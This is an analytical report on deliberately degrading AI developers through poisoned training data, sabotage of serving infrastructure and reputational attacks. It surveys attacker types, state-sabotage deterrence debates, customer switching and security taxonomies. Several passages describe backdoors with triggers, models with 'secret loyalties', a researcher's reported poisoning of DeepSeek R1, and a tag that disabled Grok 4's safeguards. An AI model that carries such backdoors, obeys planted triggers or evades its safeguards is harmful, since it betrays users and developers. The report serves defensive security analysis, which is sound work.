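# Adversarial degradation of AI systems through training data, serving infrastructure and user trust

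## What an AI developer depends on and what it means to degrade it

Adversarial degradation is the deliberate weakening of an organisation that trains AI models and offers them to users. The organisation (the *developer*) keeps its models, data and staff, but has worse models, a less reliable service, a delayed next release, or fewer people willing to rely on its products. An adversary, whether a state, a rival or a disgruntled employee, can attack three broad targets: the data the models learn from, the machines and companies that run the models for users, and users' opinion of the product.

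These openings exist because developers rely heavily on other people. A *dependency* is anything or anyone, inside or outside the developer, that has to work or be honest before the developer can train a model, run it, or expect people to trust it. A *single point of failure* is a dependency whose loss would by itself stop or corrupt everything. Few developers publish enough for an outsider to list their dependencies. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, does, so its Olmo 3 language model is a good example.

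### One model, from web crawl to user

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the Olmo 3 models along with their training data, code, logs and intermediate versions. The larger model has 32 billion parameters (also called weights), which are the numbers adjusted during training.

Ai2 took most of its raw training data from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies public web pages and gives the copies away. It started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, which held 252.6 billion documents. Ai2 therefore relied on Common Crawl to have stored the pages faithfully, and on whoever controlled each page on the day of the crawl to have put honest text there. It collected academic PDFs with its own crawler and took program code from a collection that others had drawn from the hosting site GitHub.

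The team then filtered the documents with simple rules (a blocklist of web addresses, limits on length, symbols and repetition, and a check for English), which removed about 85% of them. Three rounds of removing duplicates reduced the rest to 9.7 billion. A small classifier scored each remaining document for quality so that the team could drop low-scoring text and repeat the best up to seven times. Common Crawl text made up 76% of the resulting mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

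The dependencies at this step are easy to overlook. The classifier learned to recognize good text from public collections of questions and answers, some from Reddit and some from chatbot sessions. The team used Gemma 3, a Google model, to find PDFs with private personal information. A fault in either tool would have changed what Olmo 3 learned, even if nobody had altered a web page.

Other developers have further sources. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about training data, lists six main routes: existing public datasets, crawling, data from the developer's own products, licences, human annotators, and model-generated text. A different party controls access to each, and a developer that uses data from its own products relies partly on its users.

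*Pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, ran on up to 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Together with two short follow-on stages, it took about 47 days, including crashes and restarts. The finished reasoning model was evaluated on about day 56. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per chip-hour. Even without an attack, ordinary instability in the cluster stretched one 18-hour job over several days and wasted at least a day of a five-day run. Ai2's newer machines deepen its reliance on Nvidia. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), they are Nvidia systems, and Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation together funded the $152 million project behind them.

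*Post-training* is later training on smaller, chosen data that shapes how the model answers and acts. Olmo 3 first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse ones, then practised by trial and error, largely on tasks with checkable answers. Much of this material came from other developers' models. QwQ-32B, from China's Alibaba, wrote most of the worked solutions in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek R1, also Chinese, answered the chat and safety prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote test cases that Ai2 used to choose which programming answers to keep. Ai2 had to remove examples that mentioned other developers, and reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. So a model's traits do reach the training data it writes, and Ai2 was trusting three outside developers to have kept their own models free of tampering.

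The team relied on benchmarks to choose among candidate versions. These standard sets of test questions came mostly from other research groups, and they can miss small changes in performance. When Ettinger and colleagues ran each test three times on 14 models, scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, compared with 0.2 for MMLU, a broader knowledge test. A one-point loss on GPQA could therefore easily be mistaken for chance variation.

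The last step is serving, which means running the trained model for users. In April 2025, Ai2 put earlier Olmo models on Google Cloud's model marketplace (Ai2, 2025). It also distributes its models and datasets through Hugging Face, which hosts such files for download, and announced an expansion of that partnership in August 2026.

A publicly owned model can have much the same dependencies. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss model trained on a public supercomputer using only openly available data. Its makers honoured website owners' requests not to be crawled, even for pages crawled before the request. The model still reaches users through Hugging Face and outside companies that run it. The team built it by continuing to train the 2025 version, so it started with any flaws that nobody had noticed in that version.

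Commercial developers have more money but, if anything, depend more on other companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to describe its dependencies to investors when it filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that it relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, and that the most advanced chips come mainly from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Hindustan Times's *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity from SpaceXAI, which builds competing models. According to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, 48% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 came through its cloud providers. Some of the same companies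 therefore supply Anthropic, sell its models and compete with it.

### Theft, misuse and degradation

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies to AI the three properties that information security traditionally protects. *Confidentiality* means that model weights, training data, user prompts and model responses stay secret. *Integrity* means that nobody has changed data, code or models without authorization. *Availability* means that the service works when users need it.

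Theft is a failure of confidentiality. Anthropic warned investors about hackers working for states, insiders, and people who might take a job at the company under a false identity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A theft can be disastrous, but it leaves the developer's own model working as well as before.

Misuse also differs from degradation, because the attacker wants the model to work. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, in attempts to break into roughly 30 organisations, according to NDTV Profit. The group got past the safeguards but had no interest in making the tool worse.

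Degradation usually attacks integrity or availability, but a false story about a sound model may drive customers away even when its files are unaltered and its servers are running. The three properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability were designed for information systems, and a product's reputation does not fit neatly under any of them.

Banerjee and Aarne consider availability well covered because companies lose revenue during outages and so have every reason to prevent them. That seems right for everyday failures but less convincing for dependencies that a whole industry shares, where a company that wants a second supplier may be unable to find one. According to Financial Express in *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic told investors that efforts to build advanced chip capacity outside Taiwan are at an early stage and may not reduce the risk much in the foreseeable future.

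### Poisoning, sabotage and subversion

*Data poisoning* means placing material in training data to change the resulting model. It can cause *general quality loss*, where the model does worse on ordinary inputs, or a *backdoor*, a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the *trigger*, appears. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, gives the example of an AI system that watches a network for intruders. An attacker who has poisoned its training data adds the trigger to his own traffic, and the system lets him through, though it performs normally in every ordinary test. The same report calls it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the outside datasets and models that AI development now relies on.

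Banerjee and Aarne write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories, and they cite an account that Pliny co-wrote. In an earlier essay, Banerjee described an accident involving xAI's Grok 4. Its training data included many posts from X containing Pliny's published tricks for defeating safety rules, and afterwards a short tag with Pliny's name was enough to switch off the model's safeguards. Banerjee knew of no evidence at that time that Pliny had secretly poisoned repositories. The evidence of intent is therefore stronger for DeepSeek R1 than for Grok 4. In both cases the text was public, and nobody needed access to the developer's systems.

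The main practical difference between poisoning pretraining data and poisoning post-training data is access. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to poison pretraining data, but they won't know whether their material will survive the filters. Post-training data is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider, who can also study the filters first. Some post-training data does come from outsiders, such as the ratings users give to answers.

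Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by what the attacker wants from the model. *Model sabotage* makes the model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation, or wasteful of computing power. *Model subversion* makes it serve the attacker. They distinguish three grades of subversion: a political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions; backdoors; and "secret loyalties", where a model would pursue the attacker's interests on its own initiative, without a trigger. They judged that models at the time weren't capable of secret loyalties but might soon be.

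This report mainly covers sabotage, along with attacks on service and reputation that Banerjee and Aarne's scheme leaves out. They focus mostly on subversion, partly because they think performance monitoring and benchmarks will reveal sabotage fairly easily. They are probably right about crude attacks. But Banerjee concedes in a footnote that an attack could hurt real-world performance without lowering benchmark scores, and that a developer who does see a drop may struggle to find its source. The noise in Olmo 3's test scores supports this concern. Banerjee and Aarne also set aside bugs planted in training infrastructure to slow a developer down, though they call such attacks "quite plausible".

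Subversion and sabotage differ in purpose, but their techniques overlap. A backdoor that makes a programming assistant leak a customer's passwords is subversion, while one that makes it write broken code for one industry's software is better described as sabotage. General benchmarks would probably miss the second backdoor.

### What there is to lose

Degradation matters to a developer because users can go elsewhere. Its *competitive position* has five parts that an adversary can damage:

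- **Model quality:** how well the model does ordinary work for its users. Among the paid models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, none has kept the market lead for long, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so even a modest loss can change the order.
- **Cost per answer:** what the developer spends to produce one usable answer. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing a 97% fall in the price of AI text processing since the end of 2024. That leaves little room to absorb waste.
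- **Reliability:** how consistently the service responds, on time and in usable form. In a survey of 500 US executives that ITPro cites, 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day.
- **Speed of the next release:** how soon a better model can replace the current one. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. Anthropic also told investors that there is "no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", and that a run can last weeks or months.
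- **Users' willingness to rely on the product:** whether customers give it work that matters and keep it there. About a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from five customers, by Financial Express' account, so a few decisions to leave would show.

One fault can damage all five. In an invented example, a developer's training and serving machines share a library for numerical calculations, and a bad update to it garbles one answer in 20. Where customers' software detects the bad answers and retries, each usable answer takes 1/0.95, or about 1.05, attempts, so the cost per answer rises by about 5%. Where the errors go undetected, a job of 20 consecutive steps has only a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of finishing without one, and users conclude that the model has got worse. At busy hours the retries overload the service, and some customers get no answer. Meanwhile,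 the next model has been training with the faulty library for three weeks. The engineers cannot tell how much of that work is sound, so they go back to the last version saved before the update, which delays the release by at least three weeks. A bank that moved its document checks to a competitor during the trouble keeps them there.

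## Who might attack an AI developer, and what they could gain

An attacker needs access, the skill to use it, a motive, and a reason to think that the consequences of discovery would be tolerable. Banerjee and Aarne apply roughly these tests to four kinds of actor who might tamper with a model: states, insiders, terrorist organisations, and AI agents that have developed unintended goals. They briefly explain why they leave out criminals. They do not discuss commercial rivals or peaceful activists, so the entries below for those two groups are inferences.

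| Actor | Likely access | Skill | Motive to degrade | Cost of discovery | Banerjee and Aarne's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Break-ins, recruited staff, suppliers, public web text | Very high | Weaken another country's military or economy | Sanctions, diplomatic damage, retaliation | Most likely |
| Insider | Direct access to data, code and training machines | High, within one person's expertise | Grievance, ideology, recruitment by a state | Prosecution, civil suits | Moderately likely |
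| Ideological opponent | Public web text, sometimes a sympathetic employee | Low to moderate | Stop or shame a developer, advance a cause | Prosecution; for foreign terrorists, military retaliation | Terrorists moderately likely to try, less likely to succeed |
| Criminal | Stolen passwords, floods of traffic | Varies | Money | Prosecution | Unlikely, because it pays badly |
| Commercial rival | Public web text, hired staff, shared suppliers | High | Win customers, gain time | Lawsuits, prosecution, lost partners | Not discussed |

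Banerjee and Aarne rank states first among potential attackers, but that ranking mainly concerns subversion. In a footnote, they agree with sceptics that states were unlikely to put much effort into sabotage at the time, because the United States and China were not in an urgent race and AI was not yet instrumental to weapons development. States have usually aimed sabotage at military programmes or critical infrastructure. They cite Stuxnet, which hit a nuclear programme, and Triton, which targeted industrial control systems. Banerjee and Aarne expect states to sabotage AI once it has similar strategic importance.

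That point looks closer now. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, describes intensifying competition in military AI and warns that attacks on such systems could upset the balance between states. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that Iranian missiles have already hit Amazon data centers and knocked some American military capabilities offline. A state at war has reason to want its enemy's systems to fail, whatever it believes about future AI.

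Insiders face a less certain legal threat than the table suggests. Banerjee and Aarne note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly covers someone working for a foreign government. For anyone else, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether that law covers employees who corrupt a model through legitimate access. An insider's opportunities also depend on seniority. An executive can override security controls and present unusual access as a business need, while a junior researcher works directly with training data and weights and attracts less attention. A state that recruits either one can combine its own resources with the insider's access.

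Ideological opponents might object to how a developer gathered its data, its military contracts, or its decision to build powerful AI at all. Among such opponents, Banerjee and Aarne consider only terrorists, whose small budgets and limited skills would restrict them to crude poisoning of public datasets. Crude methods are easier to catch, although AI tools may soon give such groups better ones. Crude methods may be enough for an activist who wants to embarrass a developer, and the risk of discovery won't much deter an activist who wants public credit.

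Criminals have easier ways to make money than poisoning a model. Banerjee and Aarne compare poisoning with ransomware and theft of model weights and find the returns too small for the skill involved. They consider one scheme in which an attacker biases a model in favour of certain shares and buys them before the model's users do. The attacker would have to guess how far traders follow the model, time the purchases to its release, and avoid notice by market regulators. This is a convincing case against poisoning for profit, but it doesn't apply to outages, because a gang that can overload a service can demand money to stop without knowing anything about AI.

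Commercial rivals have the most obvious motive, since they could win the developer's customers, but they have a great deal to lose. They are often the developer's suppliers or partners, as in Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceXAI. Poisoned web pages are also hard to target at one developer. A rival that crawls the same web could poison its own next model, though it would know what to filter out.

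### The case that states will sabotage AI projects

The best-known argument that states will attack AI developers comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. MAIM relies on preemption instead of retaliation. If a country seeks dominance through superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain), its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. They might covertly spoil its training runs, attack its computers over a network or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. Critics have disputed all five of the argument's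 premises.

*A country that alone had superintelligence could dominate every other.* Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), doubt that anyone would get far enough ahead. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States, and capabilities were rising gradually. A country that fell behind could also steal the leader's model, and could protect its nuclear weapons well enough to still threaten retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a short lead could become a huge one during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. If such a recursion happens, this answers the point about gradual progress, but it is a much weaker answer to the point about theft. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax",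 and a spy who can get in to spoil a model may prefer to copy it.

*Rivals will notice in time.* Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, thinks they may well not. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives four reasons:

1. Chips, computing power and data centers are visible but reveal only part of a country's progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025.
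2. A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can confirm it.
3. The work goes on at many companies and sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs building frontier models.
4. The spying is itself provocative, since an agent who learns how far a rival has got can also steal its methods, and each side has reason to spread false information about its own progress.

A state could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. In Arnold's example, American officials see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and take it for a race to superintelligence. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), another critique, adds a problem of timing: by Hendrycks and Khoja's account, he argues that a recursion might last only days or weeks, too short for rivals to respond. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is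 a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.)

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months or years. They also say, correctly, that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. But if states can't tell a bid for dominance from a large commercial training run, they may still target a company doing ordinary work.

*Sabotage will work.* Hendrycks and Khoja note that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. The chip supply chain is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney reply that a country can rebuild a data center, move its training elsewhere, or spread the work over many sites, and that a cyberattack alone may not stop a project. But an attacker can gain from sabotage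 without stopping a project. If the leader in a race is six months ahead, a delay of a few months is worthwhile and takes far less to cause than a complete halt.

Better protection may also make deterrence between states less stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left to sustain deterrence, which would be dangerously unstable. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches humans across most tasks.) Hendrycks and Khoja likewise want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But a company can hardly agree to stay vulnerable for the sake of international stability, because many of the measures that protect it against rival states also protect it against criminals and disgruntled staff.

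*Rivals will dare to do it.* Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Governments also still regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data center as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes. They add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. The United States has never said exactly what would trigger retaliation, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

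Open discussion of such attacks has begun. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the former White House official Jacob Stokes considers what the United States could do if China reached AGI first. TechRadar quotes his judgement that cyberattacks to sabotage such a system "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", while missiles and bombs would carry the greatest risk of escalation. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, responded that talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism. Neither document shows what a government would do, but they suggest that a cautious state would try covert degradation first.

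*Knowing all this, states will hold back.* *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide here. Suppose that a nuclear first strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's weapons before he can use them. Success is worth *V*, retaliation costs *D*, and the attempt itself costs *I*. Attacking pays on average only if

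π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* > 0, or *V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *I* = 1 and *D* = 100 (invented values), an attack with a 90% chance of success is justified only if the prize is worth more than about 12. With a 10% chance, the prize must be worth more than 910. Reliable retaliation therefore makes it safe to wait. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, waiting isn't safe because the loser cannot retaliate and also suffers if the winner loses control of its AI, so both sides have reason to rush.

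Hendrycks and Khoja reject comparisons like this, because MAIM relies on disrupting a project beforehand and not on punishing anyone afterwards. They compare it instead to American action to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. They have more difficulty with an objection they quote from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The objection is that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or carries on and suffers sabotage, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, since the state would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods. This is a more modest claim than deterrence, because it allows that states may keep racing and that a good deal of sabotage may take place.

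They also hope that the threat of sabotage will lead states to accept inspections. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), which models two rivals deciding whether to show restraint, gives some reason to doubt this. As AGI seems more imminent, less time remains to punish cheating, so inspections become less effective just when the temptation to cheat is greatest.

The critics' arguments imply different risks for developers. There will be fewer attacks if sabotage doesn't work or states don't dare to try it. If states misread one another's progress and never agree on what is forbidden, there will be more, and some will be mistakes. A developer would be safest if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were entirely right, because under perfect deterrence nobody would have to carry out the threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis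 in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. Such a war could harm even developers that nobody had targeted, because most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

### How readily customers switch

The commercial gain from an attack depends on what customers do when a model gets worse. Nobody seems to have measured that directly, but economists have studied how customers respond when a competing model gets better. Most of their data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers can send requests to hundreds of models.

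Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that use of a new model rises quickly and settles within weeks, and that many apps use several models at once, which economists call *multihoming*. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), extended that work with data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The leading model typically kept its place for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60% of OpenRouter's traffic, yet none of them had existed in February. Anthropic's share reached 50% early in the year, Google's rose to just above 40% by the middle, and xAI took the lead after releasing a cheap programming model in August. The 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, again reports frequent turnover among leading models and developers.

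Much of the movement between models is within one developer's range, so customers may be more loyal to developers than it suggests. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's leading models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 seem to have added demand without immediately displacing other models. In a growing market, a developer can also lose share without losing customers. For example, if its traffic stays at 50 units while the total rises from 100 to 200, its share falls from a half to a quarter.

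Some users didn't even move to the newer model from the same developer. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop where Fradkin presented these results, calls this surprising because OpenRouter makes it easy to change models. It suggests that testing a replacement may be expensive, that customers may have built their software around one model's behavior, or that the models may suit different work.

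The Azure data shows a similar pattern among businesses. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of the firms with several models sent more than 90% of their traffic to one, and apparently used the others more as experiments than as working substitutes. These figures probably overstate how many firms had a second developer ready, because OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time, so a firm using two models could easily have been using two of OpenAI's.

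Slow service has a measurable but modest effect on use. Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same open model on the same day, allowing for lasting differences between hosts. Their estimates imply that doubling the wait for the first word of an answer goes with about 9% less use of that host. A looser comparison gives about 19%. OpenRouter's software often chooses the host automatically, so some of this drop did not come from customers' decisions. On the other hand, popular hosts may be slow because they are busy, which would hide some of the effect. These customers were also only changing hosts, which is much easier than replacing the model.

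All of this evidence comes from a narrow range of users. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many at young companies, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent traffic. Azure's customers probably include more established businesses. Neither source covers people who use a chatbot directly, who have no software to rewrite and may be quicker to leave.

### Leaving and coming back

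When customers can easily switch between AI developers, an attack is more rewarding because more of them will leave over the same fault, but they are also less likely to leave for good. For example, OpenRouter lets software makers name a fallback model to use when their first choice fails. This moves traffic away from a developer within seconds, and can move it back just as fast once the fault is repaired.

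The developer's loss is roughly the number of customers who leave, multiplied by what each pays per month and the number of months they stay away. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers who each pay $1,000 a month. If switching is easy, a serious fault might drive away 300 of them for two months, and the developer would lose $600,000. If switching is hard, perhaps only 50 leave, but they stay away for two years because returning would mean paying to rebuild and retest their software again. The developer would then lose $1.2 million. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer can't judge the damage by counting departures in the first week.

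An attacker may gain less than the developer loses. A commercial rival that sabotages one competitor bears the whole risk of discovery but shares the departing customers with every other developer. This makes the attack unattractive in a crowded market, but less so where a few developers have most of the customers. Demirer and colleagues found that in programming, health and marketing, traffic on OpenRouter was about as concentrated as if two or three equal-sized developers shared it. A rival in such a field might pick up half or more of the customers who left.

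If China damaged one American developer, many of that developer's customers would probably switch to another American developer. The attack would hurt the company but do little to weaken the United States' position, unless the company did military work that nobody else could quickly take over. A state that wants to hold back a whole industry has more reason to attack something many developers share, such as a chip supplier or a public source of training data.

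Delay may be the most valuable harm any of these attackers can cause. A leading model stays ahead for only a few months, so one released three months late may miss much of the period when it would have earned the most. The developer loses that revenue even if no existing customer leaves, and fixing the fault afterwards doesn't recover it.

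## Choosing a taxonomy of threats

A threat taxonomy is a list of the ways someone might attack a system, sorted into named categories. A developer can check the list for attacks it hasn't prepared for, but it also needs an inventory of its own components to see which ones each attack could affect. Shared names help a supplier, a customer and an auditor be sure they mean the same thing. Developers who record their incidents under those names can also pool the records and see which attacks are becoming common.

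Everyday terms are too loose for a taxonomy of threats. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that "poisoning" can refer to pretraining data, later training data, documents a model looks up while answering, its stored memories, a benchmark, or monitoring logs. If a developer reported only "a poisoning attack", its customers would not know whether to distrust the whole model or one folder of documents.

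### How four schemes divide the field

NIST, the US standards agency, sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker wants. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) first separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI, which produces text or images. Within each, it groups attacks by whether they damage availability, integrity or privacy. Generative AI has a further group for misuse, and supply chain attacks have their own heading. The report also considers the stage at which an attack happens, what the attacker controls, and how much the attacker knows about the system.

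Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, so their taxonomy omits much of what can go wrong with serving infrastructure. They also exclude unintentional flaws. NIST still offered the March 2025 edition of their report in November 2026.

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, which follows an attack step by step. A *tactic* is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, such as getting into a network, and a *technique* is how they do it, so one incident usually has several entries. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reported 15 tactics and 66 techniques in September 2025. By November there were 16 tactics and 84 techniques, according to the security company Vectra AI's guide *MITRE ATLAS explained*.

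Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS now has monthly releases and that its contributors include Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike. Users can filter techniques by the strength of the evidence, and one grade, "feasible", is for techniques that have worked in a research setting. Huwyler (2025) objects in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* that ATLAS largely omits accidental failures, such as a model growing less accurate as the world changes. This omission is a drawback for incident records, because a developer often sees the damage before knowing whether anyone caused it.

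OWASP, a community project on software security, publishes a ranked list of just ten risks for people who build applications on language models. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the entries:

1. prompt injection (slipping instructions into text that a model reads)
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency (letting a model do more than its task requires)
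4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses (faults in how an application stores and finds documents for its model)
10. improper output handling

The list mixes kinds of attack, weak components and bad results, so one incident can easily fit two entries. It also omits threats that didn't make the top ten. Earlier rankings relied on practitioners' judgement. According to ReversingLabs, the project checked that judgement for 2026 against 7,714 incident records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. The check makes the ranking better grounded, but the ranking still can't reflect attacks that developers never noticed or never disclosed, which could easily include poisoned pretraining data.

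The network equipment company Cisco has the most detailed scheme of the four. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, list 19 attacker objectives, divided into 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. They add a separate list of 22 supply chain threat types in four groups:

- **Model files:** code or triggers hidden in the files that make up a model.
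- **Tampering:** changes to training data, labels, weights or saved versions of a model.
- **Distribution:** malicious software packages, compromised download sites, and packages whose names imitate trusted ones.
- **Operation:** what happens once a compromised model is running, such as data theft or interference with logs.

This is a good checklist for anyone who downloads models or software from outside. The main framework's codes are less reliable. OB-002 means data theft in one passage and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules) in the appendix. The count of 22 is also doubtful, because the last group is said to have five types but the text lists six. Anyone who files incidents under these codes should use Cisco's online version and note the date.

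Chang and colleagues also compare their Cisco framework with its competitors on seven points, such as supply chain coverage. It gets a "yes" on all seven, and no other scheme gets more than one. At least one verdict looks out of date. The paper gives ATLAS a "no" for systems with tools or several agents, but MITRE had added techniques for AI agents to it three months earlier. None of the seven points concerns a developer's reputation.

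### Quality, cost and reputation

The schemes differ most on general quality loss, cost inflation and reputational harm, which are central to degradation.

Vassilev and colleagues put general quality loss under availability, because a model can become too bad to use, and call it *availability poisoning*. In one of their early examples, an attacker trained a spam filter on "spam" full of words from legitimate email, so that it began to block real messages. They say that monitoring usually reveals such attacks because standard performance measures fall sharply. That makes sense for a ruined spam filter, but a language model that has become slightly worse at science is still usable, and the loss can be too small to distinguish from benchmark noise. Banerjee and Aarne class the same kind of harm as a failure of integrity, so two organisations could file identical incidents under different headings.

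MITRE's ATLAS has several partly overlapping entries for quality loss. *Poison AI Model* includes "general performance degradation" and covers training on poisoned data. *Poison Training Data* is defined mostly in terms of hidden weaknesses that a trigger activates later, so it seems to fit planted web text less well than its name suggests. *Erode Dataset Integrity* covers attacks that make a dataset less useful and less trusted. *Erode AI Model Integrity* describes the motive closest to degradation, in which the attacker wears down confidence in a system and makes its owner waste time and money on repairs, but it specifies adversarial inputs and doesn't mention training.

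OWASP lists quality loss from bad training data under data and model poisoning. Chang and colleagues place training data poisoning under one objective and have a separate objective called "Sabotage / Integrity Degradation". Even so, none of the four schemes cleanly separates sabotage from subversion.

ATLAS is clearly the best taxonomy for cost inflation. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* covers attackers who overload a service to raise its owner's costs. They can send many simple requests, send a few very demanding ones, or plant instructions that lead an AI agent to waste resources. MITRE distinguishes this from hijacking, in which attackers use someone else's machines for their own work. An attacker with inside access can also add useless operations to a model so that every answer costs more to compute, which MITRE includes under *Modify AI Model Architecture*.

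OWASP's nearest entry is unbounded consumption, which whyaiman, in *OWASP Top 10 LLM Security Risks 2026*, connects with "denial of wallet", an attack on the victim's budget. Chang and colleagues have a subtechnique for cost inflation. NIST's taxonomy is weaker on cost. Its index lists inputs that make a model use unusual amounts of energy or time only under predictive AI. For generative AI, the diagram includes "increased computation", and the text describes planted instructions that make a model work on a long task before it answers. NIST places both under availability. If a developer bought more capacity and no user had to wait, the attack would cause a large bill but no loss of availability.

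The taxonomies cover attacks on reputation least well. Only MITRE's ATLAS has a named entry for them, *Reputational Harm*, with scandals and false impersonations as examples. But that entry falls under *External Harms*, which describes attackers who abuse their access to the victim's system, and someone who invents a story needs no access. OWASP's "misinformation" has traditionally meant false answers from a model, and "disinformation" in Cisco's framework also means content that a model produces, so neither term is meant to cover lies about the developer.

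Huwyler links nine kinds of threat to five kinds of loss (confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation), so a developer can record damage to reputation whatever caused it. He reports that all 133 incidents he took from a public database fitted his scheme. This is a weak test, because broad enough categories will fit almost any incident, and 81 of the incidents went into one category, misuse. The sample also includes few cases relevant to this report, since misuse, unreliable outputs and supply chain problems account for 124 incidents, which leaves at most nine for poisoning.

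### Three invented incidents

Suppose that one developer has three bad months.

In March, an AI developer finds that its new model is slightly worse at programming. Its engineers trace the loss to several thousand web pages of plausible but faulty code, which someone had published to spoil models trained on them. The loss does not depend on a trigger.

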